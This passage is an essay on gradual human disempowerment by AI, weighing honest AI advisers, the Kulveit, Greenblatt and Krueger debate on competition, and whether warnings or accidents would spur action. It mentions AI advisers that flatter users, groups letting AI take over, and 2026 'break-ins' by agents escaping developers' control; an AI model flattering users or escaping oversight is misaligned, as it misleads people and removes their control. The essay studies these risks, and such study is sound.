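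If the danger were real, everyone's AI adviser would reach a similar conclusion, and everyone would know that the others had heard it. Goldhaber thinks this shared knowledge could create enough public support to stop a race to superintelligence. Governments would also understand one another's positions better and could look for agreements that none of them wanted to break. Goldhaber warns developers not to build the advisers to promote a particular policy, because people would then have no reason to trust the advisers.

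People were hardly more willing to act on climate change after learning how many others shared their view of it, so shared knowledge alone may do less than Goldhaber hopes. Advisers would probably achieve more by arranging conditional promises, in which each person or government acts only if enough others do.

Goldhaber lists several obstacles, including AI advisers that flatter their users, AI companies that play down catastrophic risks, and the difficulty of checking whether advice is wise. Trustworthy advisers might also take longer to build than merely clever ones. Relying on them could also disempower people, because a government that asks AI how to handle every problem, including how to stay in control, has already given up some control.

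### Whether powerful people would protect everyone else

Kulveit replied to Greenblatt that chief executives and prime ministers have less freedom than they seem to. They receive money and status in return for serving their institutions, and a leader who puts human control ahead of the institution's growth may soon lose the job. Kulveit imagined an AI telling a user that only a massive reform of government would prevent disempowerment. The AI would then say that it could not legally help destabilise the government, and would offer mental health advice instead.

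David Krueger, another co-author, thought cautious groups would lose to less cautious competitors. Krueger described two groups that each ask an AI to make them as powerful as possible. One lets the AI take over if that helps, while the other insists that humans stay in charge. Krueger expected the first group to win, leaving no humans in control.

Greenblatt answered that the cautious group's AI could compete just as hard and still let people decide how to use what it gained. The group would need only a tiny share of its resources to keep its members alive. Greenblatt estimated that feeding everyone on Earth costs about 1% of world output.

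This reply assumes that developers can reliably make AI do what people want. Greenblatt also considered the case where they cannot. Suppose the cautious group is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind its rival to three months ahead. If it spends a month on safety, it wins only when it started more than a month ahead, so its chance of winning falls from one half to one third. If that month has a 50% chance of making its AI safe, the chance that it wins and stays in control is one sixth.

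Greenblatt saw this as a one-time loss, and suggested that Krueger expected competition to force people to make such sacrifices indefinitely. The difference is large, because a group that had to take the same gamble three times would have less than a 1% chance of success.

Ordinary workers would be vulnerable even if AI were perfectly obedient. Another participant in the debate imagined two companies that each spend $10,000 a month. One employs a person and five AI workers, while the other employs ten AI workers, so investors prefer the second. Greenblatt claimed only that some humans would keep control. He did not dispute that most people might lose their jobs, and said the typical person should not find his argument reassuring.

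The optimistic argument is much stronger against the fear that all humans will lose control than against the fear that most will. Self-interest gives the people who own or run AI systems a reason to keep their own power, but not to share it. If an AI warned them that everyone else was losing influence, they might believe it and still do nothing. Exxon's managers similarly had accurate forecasts of a harm that would fall mostly on other people.

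### Whether anyone could still act in time

Greenblatt's preferred remedies included giving ordinary people their own AI representatives. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, replied that states and corporations would have them too, and usually better ones. Today a person can sometimes outwit a large company because the company also has to rely on human brains. Someone with a cheap AI would probably lose to a company that could afford a much more capable one. A company could also design its AIs to work together, while individuals' AIs would serve millions of people who wanted different things.

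Kulveit still thinks personal representatives would help a little, but that people also need a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful. A reader of the essay proposed that the government give every citizen an equally capable AI, and that these AIs debate under fixed rules in a kind of giant parliament. This would reduce the advantage of the rich, but the government running the system would be strongly tempted to control it.

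Timing is another difficulty. One critic of Greenblatt's proposal argued that until AI is extremely capable, companies and governments will have the skill and money to use it better than ordinary people can. By the time AI is capable enough to make up for ordinary people's lack of skill and money, they may have no jobs and nothing to bargain with. This argument is a little too pessimistic, because people without jobs can still vote, but it is a good reason to set up any such system while governments still depend on voters.

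An honest AI could avoid some of the mistakes made by people who gave earlier warnings. Before 2008, the IMF listed many of the right dangers but didn't make clear which were urgent. An AI could give each official a ranked plan with costs, draft the necessary law and revise it when someone objected. It could also search thousands of possible agreements for one that left every party better off, as the Montreal Protocol did once rich countries agreed to help India and China pay to comply.

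Duvenaud thinks the outcome depends on how hard it is for people to coordinate. If it is too hard, "we might walk into a trap with eyes wide open". He wonders whether collective action problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. In an arms race, for instance, each side's AI diplomat might help negotiate peace. Or the diplomats might compete to make threats they could not take back, and the weaker sides might refuse any complicated deal for fear of a trick.

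Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments suggest that intelligence alone would not be enough, because when the threshold for catastrophe was uncertain, even a cleverer player would usually have gained by letting the others contribute. AI would help more by changing the players' incentives, for example by making it easier to detect cheating or to write agreements that penalise it.

In the LessWrong debate, one participant compared an honest AI to the IPCC, an "oracle" that governments have consulted for decades without doing enough. An opponent replied that the IPCC's outlook was less dire than this implied. The climate record partly supports both, since governments missed most of their early targets but their policies have helped lower projected warming.

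Partial action may be worth less against disempowerment than against climate change. Every tenth of a degree of warming avoided reduces the damage, even if people miss their target, but people who lose influence more slowly may still lose it all. Disempowerment would also weaken voters, workers and perhaps elected officials while they were deciding what to do, whereas CFCs did not weaken the governments trying to ban them. The time to act could therefore run out well before most people felt any harm.

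### Resistance before the harm arrives

People may resist much earlier than Kulveit and colleagues assume. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that their scenario leaves out organised conflict and includes feedback that speeds up disempowerment but none that slows it down. Luddite textile workers in England smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens many skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than those workers were. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, which he calls a "social singularity".

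If he is right, an AI's warning could matter most by mobilising people while they still have some leverage. But past protests partly support Kulveit and colleagues. The Luddites lost after the British government sent troops and made machine-breaking punishable by death. Hollywood's screenwriters won limits on the use of AI in 2023, when they went on strike while the studios still needed them.

Duvenaud told Wiblin that later protests might backfire. If 30 or 40% of people had no work and could protest full-time, he expected governments to restrict their freedom to keep the state from collapsing. He thought that politicians would keep promising human oversight, but that competition would leave them no workable way to provide it.

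### How the odds add up

A simple calculation shows why a warning can fail even when each step towards action is likely. Suppose an AI's warning has an 80% chance of passing each of the six steps, from being heard to producing measures that last. If the steps are independent, the chance that it passes all six is

0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

Suppose there are three separate warnings, and each has this chance of leading to action. If these are also independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

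1 − (1 − 0.262)³ ≈ 60%

The 80% is only an illustration, and neither independence assumption is safe. A government that takes one step is probably more capable or more worried than average, so it is more likely to take the next. Suppose half of societies have a 95% chance at each step and the other half have a 65% chance. The average is still 80%, but the chance of passing all six steps rises to about 41%. In this example, a society that fails to act on its first warning is probably one of the less capable ones, so its chance of acting on the second is only about 22%.

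Later attempts may also be harder because people have less influence by then. The last row of the table shows the result if the chance at each step falls from 80% for the first warning to 70% for the second and 60% for the third.

| Assumption | One warning | At least one success in three |
|---|---|---|
| 80% at every step, all independent | 26% | 60% |
| One society, equally likely to have 95% or 65% at each step | 41% | 60% |
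| 80% at each step, then 70%, then 60% | 26% | 38% |

Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds in different political systems, which could give humanity several separate chances. But if Krueger is right about competition, a country that kept humans in charge could lose influence to others that did not.

### Whether a visible accident would help

*Will there be warning shots?* (2025) advises against counting on an AI accident to persuade the world to act before a worse disaster, as some people hope it will. It is an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that calls for a halt to frontier AI development. After a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, NASA's engineers identified the probable causes and redesigned the spacecraft. AI developers, however, usually cannot trace bad behaviour to its exact cause, so they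 retrain the AI until it misbehaves less often.

People might also draw the wrong lesson from an AI accident. A superintelligent AI would not make a clumsy mistake that left people time to shut it down, so any accident that served as a warning would probably involve a weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to create a deadly virus, for example, companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

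If Anyone Builds It cites COVID-19 as a precedent. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from a laboratory, but the possibility alone seemed a good reason to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Such research was still largely unrestricted worldwide in August 2025. After the attacks of September 11, the United States made the opposite error and overthrew the government of Iraq, which had not carried them out. Some American officials had already wanted to do this, and the attacks gave them an opportunity. A minor AI accident could lead to a ban on superintelligence in the same way, but only if people in government already had a proposal ready.

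The AI break-ins of 2026 led to better containment and short pauses, but not to binding limits on the speed of development. Those responses were sensible for agents that escape their developers' control, but they do little about gradual disempowerment, in which AI does what its owners want and people hand it more and more decisions. Better containment could speed this up, because companies would feel safer delegating work to AI.

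An accident caused by people relying too much on machines would be more informative. In 2009 the autopilot on an Air France jet disconnected, the pilots lost control, and the plane crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Investigators eventually recovered the flight recorders from the seabed, which showed what the pilots had done, and recommended more training in flying by hand. Investigators could learn as much from a failure at a bank or hospital only if the institution had recorded which decisions its staff still made and which they had left to AI.
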